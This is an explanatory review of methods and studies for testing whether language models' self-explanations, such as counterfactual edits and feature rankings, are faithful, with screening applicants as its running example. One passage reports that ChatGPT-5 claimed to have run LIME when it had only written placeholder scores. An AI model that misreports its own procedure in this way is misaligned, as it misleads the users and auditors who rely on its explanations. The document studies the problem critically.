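A tester can check whether asking for an explanation changes the decision by running the same applications with and without that request. Suppose 6 of 200 decisions change when the answer-only prompt is run twice, but 30 change when the prompt also asks for reasons. The extra 24 suggest that the explanations apply to a partly different set of decisions. Accuracy alone might not reveal this, since 12 corrected mistakes and 12 new ones would leave it unchanged.

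### A new session for the check

When the model proposes an edited résumé that should get a "yes", the tester has to submit it in a new session, because the old one shows which answer the user wants. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. Seven open-weight models produced counterfactuals on six datasets, and each model then answered its own edited text both in a new session and with its original answer and the request for the edit still in view.

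In one of their examples, they asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to revise a maths problem about the weight of a box of sweets so that the answer would change from 16 pounds to 25. The model raised the starting weight from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new session it answered 26, so the counterfactual failed. In the original chat, a model could pass the check by repeating the 25 from the user's request without solving the problem.

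| Task and model | Flip rate in a new session | Flip rate with the history in view |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 86% |
| Maths problems, Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 85% |
| Maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 61% |
| Predicting income, Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 99% |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people, Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 77% |
| Film reviews, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 54% |

On the maths problems, the history raised the flip rate for all seven models. On decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, it lowered the rate for five of them. The rise is easy to explain because the target number was in the chat. The rate might have fallen because models stuck to the answer they had already given, but Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left both the answer and the request in view, so their results don't show the effect of each separately.

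Because the effect can raise or lower a score, no fixed correction can repair the result of a check that a tester ran in the wrong session. The effect can also reverse a comparison between models. On the decisions about people, Llama 3.3 70B scored 90 percent and Mistral Small 84 percent in a new session, but with the history in view, Llama scored 77 percent and Mistral 90 percent.

The tester should keep the decision prompt, the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the temperature (which controls randomness) the same in the new session. A new chat in a consumer app may still use memories saved from earlier chats, so the tester should turn memory off or use the developer interface. To study the effect of chat history, the tester can add it as a separate condition.

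The unedited résumé also serves as a control. If it often gets a "yes" in a new session, something other than the edit has changed. Leaked history is harder to spot, but one sign is an answer that matches the target when the edited text no longer supports it, such as 25 for a problem whose solution is 22. For a résumé, the tester could ask for an edit that leads to a "yes" and then submit an obviously worse application in the same session. A "yes" to that application would suggest the model is following the earlier request.

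### The size of the edit

A counterfactual can pass the check and still teach the applicant very little. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which predates the simulatability study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues. They used tasks small enough to map completely. In one, seven models had to predict from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were only 1,920 possible people, and the researchers collected each model's answer for every one. This gave them each model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other. They could also look up the answer to any counterfactual, so no chat history could affect it.

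They then asked for counterfactuals in two ways. The unconstrained request was to revise the data so that the model's answer would change. The minimal request was to make the smallest such revision, and it included a definition of size. On the income data, the average flip rate was 97.1 percent for the unconstrained request and 36.3 percent for the minimal one.

| Model | Unconstrained edit | Minimal edit |
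|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 100% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.5% | 10.3% |

To measure the size of an edit, Mayne and colleagues divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and took the average:

distance = average of (change in feature / range of feature)

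Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma, but would predict a high one if the person were at least 38. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years, so the distance to the nearest successful edit is (8/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.05. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a bachelor's degree, five steps higher on the education scale, the distance is (15/79 + 5/23)/2, or about 0.20. The excess distance is the difference between the two, about 0.15. For GPT-4.1, the average excess for successful edits was also about 0.15 under the unconstrained request, and about 0.03 under the minimal one.

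In a task about house prices, the unconstrained request produced even larger edits. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it returned the largest house the data allowed in 46 percent of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any model or person would classify that house as expensive, so the flip shows only that the boundary lies somewhere between the original house and the largest one. It doesn't show whether a smaller change, such as one more bathroom, would have been enough.

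Similarly, an edit that turns the biologist's résumé into an ideal candidate's doesn't show whether a short course would be enough, or whether the degree mattered at all. A minimal edit would show this if it changed the decision. If it doesn't, it does more harm than the larger edit, because the applicant may spend a year on a change that doesn't affect the decision.

Mayne and colleagues considered three possible reasons the minimal edits failed so often, including an unstable boundary and a misunderstanding of the distance measure. To test whether the boundary was too unstable for a model to aim for, they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that had failed, 91.4 percent failed under every version. Misunderstanding the distance measure could explain some failures by the models that don't reason before answering, which picked the closest of four houses only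 58 to 72 percent of the time. It couldn't explain o3's failures, because o3 always picked the right house.

The third possibility was that models don't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt to do so. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general. The researchers then wrote a six-step prompt that told the model to propose a revision, predict what it would answer in a new session, adjust the revision, and repeat for at least five candidates. The flip rate on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the edits became slightly larger. The model now predicted its own answers, but was often wrong.

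The paper's title claims slightly more than these figures support. Under the minimal request, the models had to land just past the boundary, where a tiny error means failure. A model with a rough but unbiased estimate of its boundary would fall short about half the time, so the results for GPT-4.1, Gemma and o3 on the income data are consistent with some self-knowledge. Success rates of 10 to 15 percent suggest that a model consistently changes too little. As Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, the measure of excess distance covers only successful edits, so it doesn't show whether the failed edits just missed or fell far short. All seven models also date from 2025 or earlier.

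Another way to limit an edit is to have the model first list the words or phrases behind its answer, and then change only those. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tried this with mixed results. On the decisions about people, Llama 3.3 70B's successful edits shrank from 30 to 11 percent of the text, but its flip rate fell from 90 to 47 percent. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same model's edits doubled in size, although the prompt asked for minimal changes. The paper also reports a gain for Mistral Small on the maths problems, from 0 to 72 percent. That figure may come from two swapped columns, because at a higher temperature the same prompt gave 1 percent in a new session and 67 percent with the history in view.

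A tester should therefore set the same limit in every prompt, preferably a concrete one such as "change one field". It is also worth repeating the test with different limits, because flip rates of, say, 20, 55 and 95 percent for one, two and three changed fields would be far more informative than a single figure. A near-perfect flip rate with much the same edited résumé for every applicant suggests that the limit is too loose. If the limit is too tight, many edits will fail, including some that would succeed with slightly more room.

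The wording of the request affected the results much less than the limit did. Mayne and colleagues wrote 20 versions of each request for Llama 3.3 70B on house prices. The flip rate stayed near 100 percent across one set and near 10 percent across the other, so a tester who had varied only the wording would have concluded from either set that the method was robust.

### The names of the features

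Paraphrase distorts comparisons of rankings as well as comparisons of edits. If the screening model lists "degree, experience, skills" on one run and "field of study, work history, technical abilities" on the next, a program that compares the text will count all three items as changed. Giving the model a fixed list of names avoids this.

Pawar and colleagues, researchers at the American bank BNY, compared 13 prompt formats before running their main study in 2026. In each format, they asked the model for the three features that had most influenced a decision, in order of importance. They varied the layout (numbers, letters or bullets), the tone, the form of the response, and whether they told the model about the evaluation. Twelve formats allowed any feature names, and one required names from a list.

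To isolate the effect of the list, they compared the prompt with an otherwise matching one that had no list. They ran each input again and calculated positional instability, the share of the three positions where the text had changed. The list cut instability from 0.929 to 0.235 in the task of choosing a financial advisor for a client, and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the task of rating how risky a user's prompt was.

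Pawar and colleagues point out that part of this improvement comes only from removing paraphrase, but they don't report how much. A tester could estimate this by mapping the free-text names to the fixed ones afterwards and recalculating instability. If instability falls to about 0.24, the models were already giving much the same reasons, and the list only made them easier to count. If it stays well above that, the list changed which reasons the models gave.

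The remaining instability is considerable. A value of 0.235 means that each repeat changes, on average, about 0.7 positions out of three. The measure can't distinguish a new feature from a reordering, since swapping the second and third features counts as two changes. I suggest reporting separately how often the set of three features changes and how often only their order does.

The main study tested whether the features on these tidier lists had influenced the decisions. It covered 100 invented clients, each with 18 features, and 100 invented prompts, each with three or four risky passages from eight categories. The "eight models" are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, so only five are distinct. The researchers used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau, to compare the model's ranking of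 the three cited features with their necessity and sufficiency scores.

| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An uncited feature beats the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature beats the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

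The rankings are somewhat informative, but they don't reliably put the strongest feature first. The averages also hide wide differences between models. For necessity in the risk task, the correlation was 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.01 for Haiku 4.5. The prompt had even encouraged the models to consider the two properties that the study measured, which were whether changing a feature would alter the outcome and whether one feature alone would determine it.

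Luck may have inflated the 58 percent figure for advisors, because the comparison picks the strongest of a client's 15 uncited features after only three trials each. If each feature changed the answer 30 percent of the time and the trials were independent, at least one would get a perfect score in about a third of cases. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, since repeated trials at temperature 0 tend to agree, but retesting the top-scoring uncited features would show how many still score as high. The three cited features also had a slightly higher average necessity score than the three strongest uncited ones (0.584 against 0.561). The models were often leaving out features about as influential as those they cited, which is a milder fault than citing irrelevant ones.

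In the risk task, the models' explanations cited "jailbreak attempt" (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules) most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations may favour whichever category seems most critical overall. A reviewer who counted citations would therefore get a distorted picture of what drove the ratings, even if the models cited the same categories consistently.

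The GPT-5.4 results show most clearly that a reproducible explanation need not be faithful. The explanations for advisor choices were very similar across the four levels of reasoning effort, scoring 0.83 out of 1 for overlap in the cited features and 0.94 for agreement on their order. Yet the correlation between the stated ranking and necessity ranged from 0.19 to 0.45. The share of advisor explanations that left out a feature with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76 percent without reasoning to 40 percent at the highest level, but the correlation with necessity peaked at the medium level.

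A fixed list also limits the model to citing what is on it, so a list of degree, experience, skills and postcode could never reveal that the applicant's name had affected the decision. Adding "name" makes that answer possible, but may also lead a model to mention it without cause. One remedy is to include an "other" option and run a smaller set of free-text requests alongside the list. If those requests repeatedly produce a reason that fits none of the listed items, the list is incomplete. The tester should also shuffle the list for some runs. If the citations follow the list's order, the model is responding to the list more than to the résumé.

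The prompts also need to request the same number of features. In a pilot with 40 cases per task, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, rank every feature. In 55 percent of responses for advisor choices, a feature ranked below third had a higher necessity score than one of the top three. A longer list would have included more of the influential features, so a prompt that requests five features would have an advantage on omissions over one that requests three.

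Worked examples are a riskier way to fix the format than a list of names, because the model may copy scores from them. Huang and colleagues tried them in 2023 to get finer scores than ChatGPT's usual 0.5 or 0.75. The new scores looked more precise, but in one case the model gave "great" 0.825, the same score as in an example, and gave more than a dozen words 0.033, the example's score for "the".

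Pawar and colleagues also tried four more elaborate ways of producing the ranking. One had the model simulate what would happen if the input changed. Another broke the decision into parts before ranking the features, a third combined several rankings, and the last had the model draft, criticise and revise its explanation. The effects varied between models and tasks, and none of the four consistently brought the rankings closer to the necessity scores. This exploratory comparison measured how well the models ordered their features and did not test whether any of the prompts helped them choose better ones.

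## Rewording a plain request

After fixing the form of the request, a tester changes only its wording. One applicant might ask why the model rejected their application, and another might ask what led to the rejection. A good method should work equally well for both. The comparison is fair only if both versions ask for the same thing.

### Versions with the same meaning

Madsen and colleagues varied the target of the edit, the persona and the mask word. The simulatability study by Mayne and colleagues varied the professional role. For the screening model, the versions might look like this:

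| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Edit the résumé so that the answer is 'yes'." | "Edit the résumé so that the answer becomes the opposite of what it is now." |
| Persona | "Would you interview this applicant?" | "Would a human interview this applicant?" |
| Mask word | "Replace the important words with REDACTED." | "Replace the important words with REMOVED." |
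| Role | "You are a recruitment assistant." | "You are a recruiter who specialises in software engineers." |

Madsen and colleagues wrote six prompts for each type of explanation by combining three personas ("you", "a human" or none) with either two targets (explicit and implicit) or two mask words. An explicit target names the new answer, while an implicit target asks only for a different one.

Two versions of a request have the same meaning if any good response to one would also be a good response to the other. Swapping REDACTED for REMOVED passes this test. Asking about "a human" instead of the model is more doubtful, because a model that is stricter than most recruiters should give different answers about itself and about them. Madsen and colleagues used the same persona in the decision prompt and the explanation request, so they at least compared each explanation with the kind of decision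 it described. Giving the model a new role can also change the standard it applies.

Changing one word in a prompt can change the task. Flip rates dropped when Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit instead of any edit, but finding the smallest edit is harder, so the drop doesn't count as sensitivity to wording.

A chat model can write more versions of a prompt than a tester would think of. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write three alternative versions of its prompt for labelling work tasks by their exposure to automation. The model could change the words, sentence structure and section order, but had to keep every field name, permitted value, numerical threshold and rule. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, the three versions agreed with the original 84 to 89 percent of the time about whether a task was exposed.

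Simple programs can catch some changes of meaning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote maths problems, and a program rejected any version whose numbers differed from the original's. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept the answer options in their original order, so only the phrasing of the question changed. For the screening model, a program could confirm that every version has the same permitted answers, edit limit and feature names.

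No such program would flag the change from "What counted against this applicant?" to "What are this applicant's weaknesses?", even though a model could answer the second question without considering its decision at all. A person therefore needs to read every version before the results are in, so that nobody can drop a version because its result was inconvenient.

### Llama 2 under six wordings

Madsen and colleagues gave the models four tasks: classifying 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative, solving 1,000 simple puzzles about where someone was, answering 600 multiple-choice questions about short stories, and determining in 277 cases whether one text followed from another. They tested all six wordings on Llama 2 70B. They also gave five open-weight models (Llama 2 and Falcon in two sizes each, and Mistral 7B) a default prompt that had no persona, stated the target explicitly and used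 the word REDACTED.

Rewording the prompt with a different persona or mask word had little effect on how faithful Llama 2 70B's explanations were, whatever their type, or on how accurate its answers were. The task, the model and the type of explanation had a large effect on faithfulness.

| Explanation | More faithful | Less faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Llama 2 and Mistral on most other tasks; Falcon on all tasks |
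| Feature attribution | Mistral 7B on film reviews; Llama 2 70B on location puzzles and text pairs | Llama 2 70B on film reviews and stories; Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B generally |
| Redaction | Falcon 40B on film reviews and stories; Llama 2 70B on location puzzles and text pairs | Llama 2 70B on film reviews and stories |

On film reviews, Llama 2 70B seemed to explain itself well when tested with counterfactuals but not when tested with feature attributions. Model size didn't reliably predict how well a model explained itself either. Mistral 7B was far better at naming the important words in a review than any other model, including one ten times its size.

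The task may matter because some answers are easier to change than others. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) points out that swapping a few emotional words can reverse the sentiment of a film review. Changing whether one text follows from another often requires changing the people, actions or relations described.

The implicit target was the one exception to the finding on wording. It made a difference on the puzzles and the stories, where the model chose from a list of answers. Suppose a model assigns applicants to one of four departments, and its edits only scramble the choice at random. An edit aimed at "sales" would succeed 25 percent of the time, and an edit aimed at any department other than the original choice would succeed 75 percent. The second prompt would look three times as good only because more answers count as a success. The tester can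 make the comparison fair by counting any changed answer as a success under both prompts. The problem doesn't arise with a yes-or-no decision, because only one other answer exists.

The finding that Llama 2 is stable under rewording covers only one model and six prompts that share most of their text, and none of the prompts resembles an applicant's "why?". Madsen and colleagues published the faithfulness scores as charts, so the exact size of the "little effect" is unknown. They also took only one response per prompt, with a fixed random seed and a low temperature, so they could not compare the effect of rewording with the variation between repeated responses to the same prompt.

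### What a failed check proves

Madsen and colleagues accept that a failed check doesn't prove a model unable to explain itself, because another wording or another attempt might have worked. Testing six wordings does little to rule this out. Even if the six were a random sample of everything users might type and all of them failed, up to 39 percent of all wordings could still succeed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The six are near-copies of one prompt, so they represent much less of what users might type than a random sample would.

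Retrying the same prompt seems less promising. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sampled five explanations per question and used feature attributions to score each for self-consistency. In one comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of the five averaged 7.6 points and the best 8.5. After training for self-consistency, even the worst averaged 9.2. Doi and colleagues also made explanations more faithful by training models on one-word explanations, and the improvement carried over to longer explanations and new classification tasks. These results suggest that training can correct failures, but training changes a model's weights, so the results don't show that the original model would have passed with a better prompt.

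An applicant who has received a wrong explanation isn't helped by the possibility that another prompt would have worked, which is why Madsen and colleagues require every natural wording to produce faithful explanations. That standard is sensible for a system the public uses, but no model could meet it literally, because some explanations will fail under any wording. A tester therefore has to set a minimum score in advance and apply it to the worst wording. The worst score is also partly due to chance. If six wordings all have a true flip rate of 60 percent and the tester tries each on a separate sample of 100 applications, the lowest of the six results will average about 54 percent. With 20 wordings, it will average about 51 percent. Retesting the worst wording on new applications would show how much of its low score was due to chance.

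Who uses the wording also matters. If only one applicant in a hundred would phrase the question that way, an average over all applicants will barely reflect the failure. But if those applicants have something in common, such as writing in a second language, the method fails a whole group.

Llama 2's explanations failed consistently on some tasks under all six wordings, so its poor results do not depend on this standard. An applicant who chose carefully among the wordings would have done no better on those tasks.

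### Human rationales and newer models

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, also used plain requests. They asked four models from the Llama and Mistral families which words supported their answers, and compared the replies with words that people had marked in the same texts. The texts were film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and news articles about forced labour.

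In early trials without a length limit, the model returned 80 percent of the words in a review as its reasons, while people had marked about 30 percent. Brandl and Eberle then set a maximum number of words, which reduced the share for English reviews to between 14 and 32 percent, depending on the model. The drop shows how much a plain request can leave unspecified, but it isn't evidence of sensitivity to wording, because a limit changes the form of the request.

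Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used here, is 1 for identical choices and about 0 for agreement by chance. On English reviews, three of the models scored 0.53 to 0.60 against the human choices, and Mixtral scored 0.32 to 0.35. On the news articles, scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a conventional method that traces an answer back through the network, agreed with people little better than chance.

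The self-explanations were more plausible than the conventional method's, but not clearly more faithful. Brandl and Eberle masked the words that the models, the conventional method and people had chosen, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The effects were similar for all three. Because the people had marked words without access to the model, a model could do as well by picking words that would sway any reader, without drawing on any information about its own decision process. The conventional method also often gave the most weight to words in the instructions, which people could not mark.

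The study by Mayne and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds evidence that models draw on some self-knowledge. Its 7,000 pairs of similar questions cover health, business and ethics. NSG, the share of an observer's errors that the explanations remove, ranged from 11 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 scored 35 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 28 percent, so the strongest models didn't have the most helpful explanations.

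The advantage of a model's own explanations over external ones was small. It was largest for the GPT-5 models, which scored 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with external ones. Across the five families, external explanations kept 88 to 95 percent of the gain. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 still had an 8.9-point advantage from its own explanations (95 percent interval 4.5 to 13.2), so hidden reasoning can't account for all of the advantage.

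One case shows where the advantage of a model's own explanation comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short service, while Sonnet's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and longer service, GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted this change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did after reading Sonnet's.

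Mayne and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording by giving Qwen3-32B three versions of the prompt on three of the datasets. For heart disease, they told the model it was a "medical diagnosis assistant", a physician or a cardiologist.

| Role in the prompt | Observer accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.2% | 80.5% | 27.4% | 23.7 to 30.8 |
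| Professional | 71.4% | 79.9% | 29.9% | 26.4 to 33.4 |
| Specialist | 71.3% | 78.9% | 26.3% | 22.8 to 29.7 |

For the general version, the explanations raised accuracy by 7.3 points out of a possible 26.8, or 27.2 percent. The published figure of 27.4 differs only because the accuracies in the table are rounded. The professional version has the highest NSG, although observers with explanations were slightly more accurate under the general version. Observers of the professional version started from a lower accuracy, and the explanations removed a larger share of their errors.

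The intervals overlap heavily, and Mayne and colleagues found no significant effect of wording. But with intervals this wide, the test could easily miss a real difference of four points, about the size of the largest advantage any family had from its own explanations. The role was also part of the prompt that asked for the answer, so it may have changed some of the decisions. The versions differ in more than the role, since the assistant and the cardiologist had to explain in detail, while the physician only had to provide reasoning.

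The three wordings differ by 3.6 points, much less than the tasks do. Average NSG across the 18 models was 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas and 42.8 percent on diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made observers' predictions much worse (−30.4 percent). *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) likewise found that explanations helped both people and chat models predict answers, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the similar cases were constructed.

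### Individual explanations behind a stable average

Both tests of wording compare averages, and an average can stay the same while individual explanations change. Suppose a tester tries six wordings on 100 applicants and finds a flip rate of 50 percent every time. The same 50 applicants might get a faithful explanation under every wording, or every applicant might get a faithful one under three wordings and an unfaithful one under the other three. The worst wording has the same score in both cases, but in the second case any applicant could get an unfaithful explanation, depending on the wording.

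*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses a measure that separates the two cases. For each item, it gives the chance that two different wordings, picked at random, lead to the same outcome:

agreement = sum of n(n − 1) over all outcomes / V(V − 1)

Here V is the number of wordings and n is the number that lead to a given outcome. For an applicant whose explanation passes under all six wordings, agreement is (6 × 5) / (6 × 5), or 1. With three passes and three failures, it is (3 × 2 + 3 × 2) / (6 × 5), or 0.4.

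Examples in Madsen and colleagues' appendix show that a model's explanations can change while the score stays the same. In one, Llama 2 70B had to redact the important words in a negative review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly. It redacted three words under some wordings and seven under others. With the "you" persona, changing REDACTED to REMOVED alone cut the number from seven to three. All six versions left "awful" and "worst" in place and failed the check, so the score stayed the same. When the prompt asked for a list of important words instead, the model gave "awful" and "worst" all six times. It still judged the review negative without those words, so an explanation that never changed also failed.

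In one puzzle, Mary has gone back to the office, and the model has to edit the text to change the answer. It moved her to the hallway under all six wordings. The edit failed the check five times, four of them because the model still answered "office". It passed only under the "human" persona with an implicit target, where the edited text still contained the model's own comment that a person would now answer "hallway". That comment probably caused the pass, so the result changed for a reason unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

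Two examples can't show how common such changes are, and neither Madsen and colleagues nor Mayne and colleagues report a rate. Most of the evidence on individual examples concerns answers rather than explanations. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions usually moved average accuracy by no more than 5 percent, but many individual answers changed. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding nonsense words to prompts hardly changed average performance, but lowered it by as much as 53 percent on the worst-affected tenth of examples. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) measures the share of multiple-choice questions whose answer depends on the prompt, and notes that extending this to free text is difficult. That difficulty may be one reason comparable figures for explanations are scarce.

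*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) comes closer, although it reworded the case rather than the request. It changed the pronouns in medical questions and compared the models' written reasoning. Most pairs were very similar, but in a small share the reasoning diverged, sometimes because the model treated a different symptom as decisive. An average similarity score would hide these differences, which matter most to a patient.

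Context can also shift what models report about themselves. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how unpleasant a task was and could use a reset tool that had no effect on the task. After using it, Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 and Grok 4's from 4.52 to 3.14. These ratings describe a state rather than explain a decision, but they give reason not to assume that newer models' accounts of themselves are stable.

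Some explanations will change even if the wording stays the same, as Pawar and colleagues found when they repeated identical requests. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured the same problem in a chat model that compared pairs of answers. Total scores from three identical runs were within about a point of each other, but an average of 21.2 percent of individual verdicts differed between any two runs. Changing the judging criteria altered 26.9 percent of verdicts, only 6.7 percentage points more than repetition alone would explain.

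## Comparing zero-shot with engineered prompts

Some engineered prompts ask for an explanation in a set form, while others also tell the model how to work it out. An auditor could ask about the biologist's rejection in either way. A prompt that sets only the form might read:

```
Score each part of the résumé from 0 to 1 by how much it contributed to your "no".
```

A prompt that sets the method as well might read:

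```
Take each part of the résumé in turn. Imagine it were missing and decide again.
Score it 1 if your answer would change and 0 if it would not.
```

Teofili and colleagues distinguish asking a model for an explanation, as the shorter prompt does, from telling it how to compute one. They argue that prescribing a procedure tests how well the model carries it out, rather than the explanation it would have given otherwise. If the instructed scores are wrong, the model may have misjudged what it would decide without the degree, or it may have ignored the procedure and guessed. Even if the scores are right, an applicant who types "why?" may get a wrong answer.

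An instructed explanation can still be useful. An employer who builds the longer prompt into a button, for instance, only needs scores that pass the checks. But the instructing prompts described so far, including the six-step prompt for minimal edits and some of the four exploratory prompts at BNY, brought little or no consistent gain. The output may also describe the model as having followed a procedure that it never carried out.

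In a preprint version of their study, Teofili and colleagues asked three models how they had arrived at their feature scores and counterfactuals, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a conventional method that edits the input many times, collects the model's answers and fits a simple formula to them. But it had written its scores in a single reply, without collecting any such answers, and in several replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama 3.1 8B described different methods for different records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently described a simple rule of thumb and stated that it had not run LIME. Claude's account is the most believable of the three, but it is also a self-explanation, and its consistency doesn't show that Claude followed the rule.

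To find out what the model would decide without the degree, a tester should therefore use software to remove it from the résumé and submit the edited version in a new session. The tester can then explain the decision from the test result, and the model's own explanation adds little.

Worked examples fall somewhere in between. They don't prescribe a method, but ten examples that all give the degree a high score come close to giving the model the answer.

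### Three prompts for matching records

Teofili and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of zero-shot and engineered prompts for self-explanations. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B decide whether two database records described the same thing. Seven of the ten datasets were existing collections, such as product listings. The other three were synthetic, so the models could not have seen them in training. One covered fictional books, another covered fictional car parts, and the third was a stress test with 105 fields per record.

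The zero-shot prompt defined feature attributions and counterfactuals, then asked for a yes-or-no answer, a score for every feature and an edited pair of records that would reverse the answer. This is a plain request as defined here, though it is far more detailed than anything an applicant would type. The chain-of-thought prompt also asked for intermediate reasoning steps. The few-shot prompt added five matching and five non-matching pairs of records to the zero-shot prompt as examples, each with both kinds of explanation.

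The models often ranked the features differently when the prompt changed. These are the average values of Kendall's tau across the ten datasets:

| Model | Zero-shot and chain-of-thought | Zero-shot and few-shot | Chain-of-thought and few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.63 means that two prompts put about 82 percent of feature pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.31 means about 66 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the zero-shot ranking was compared with another prompt's ranking, Claude and Llama had taus between 0 and 0.5 on most individual datasets. On the records with 105 fields, no model had a tau above 0.24 for any pair of prompts.

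Some of this disagreement might occur even with the same prompt. Teofili and colleagues ran everything five times at temperature 0 and found that average scores varied little between runs, but they don't report how often individual rankings changed. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.31 and 1 comes from the prompt.

Faithfulness was measured by the area under the occlusion curve for feature attributions (lower is better) and by the flip rate for counterfactuals. Both tests were run on whole fields, such as a book's title, and on single words.

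| Measure and model | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion area, fields: ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Occlusion area, fields: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Occlusion area, fields: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Occlusion area, words: ChatGPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion area, words: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Occlusion area, words: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
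| Flip rate, words: ChatGPT-5 | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Flip rate, words: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Flip rate, words: Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 65% | 71% |

Teofili and colleagues report that both engineered prompts significantly improved faithfulness and flip rates for field-level explanations from ChatGPT-5 and Llama, but that the differences largely disappeared for single words. Their averages support the field-level claim for few-shot prompts but not for chain-of-thought prompts, which left the occlusion area for fields slightly larger in both models. Llama's increase comes from one dataset of restaurant records, where the area rose from 0.10 to 0.90. Without that dataset, its average falls from 0.31 to 0.25. ChatGPT-5 has no such outlier, and the chain-of-thought prompt helped it on five datasets, hurt it on four and made no difference on one.

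The published flip rates for fields are identical for ChatGPT-5 and Llama in all 30 combinations of dataset and prompt, so one of the two sets is almost certainly a copying error. The rates look better with chain-of-thought, rising from 71 to 79 percent for ChatGPT-5, but those figures may be the miscopied ones.

The few-shot result for ChatGPT-5 is more solid, because the occlusion area for fields shrank on all ten datasets. The size of the reduction is less certain, because more than two fifths of the average gain comes from one dataset, the fictional books, where the area fell from 0.43 to 0.06. Teofili and colleagues give a p-value below 0.001 for the few-shot comparison, but a paired t-test on the ten published averages gives about 0.03 because of that dataset's large contribution. The few-shot prompt also closed only part of the gap to CERTA, a conventional method that repeatedly edits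 the records and observes the model's answers. CERTA's average area for fields was 0.03 or 0.04 for each model.

For Claude, only two of twelve comparisons between prompts were significant. Both favoured few-shot over zero-shot, one on the occlusion area for words and the other on the flip rate for fields, which rose from 79 to 83 percent. Teofili and colleagues conclude that Claude's explanations are largely insensitive to the prompt, but this applies only to their average faithfulness. Claude's rankings agreed poorly from one prompt to another, so the content of the explanations changed even though the average was stable, as with rewording.

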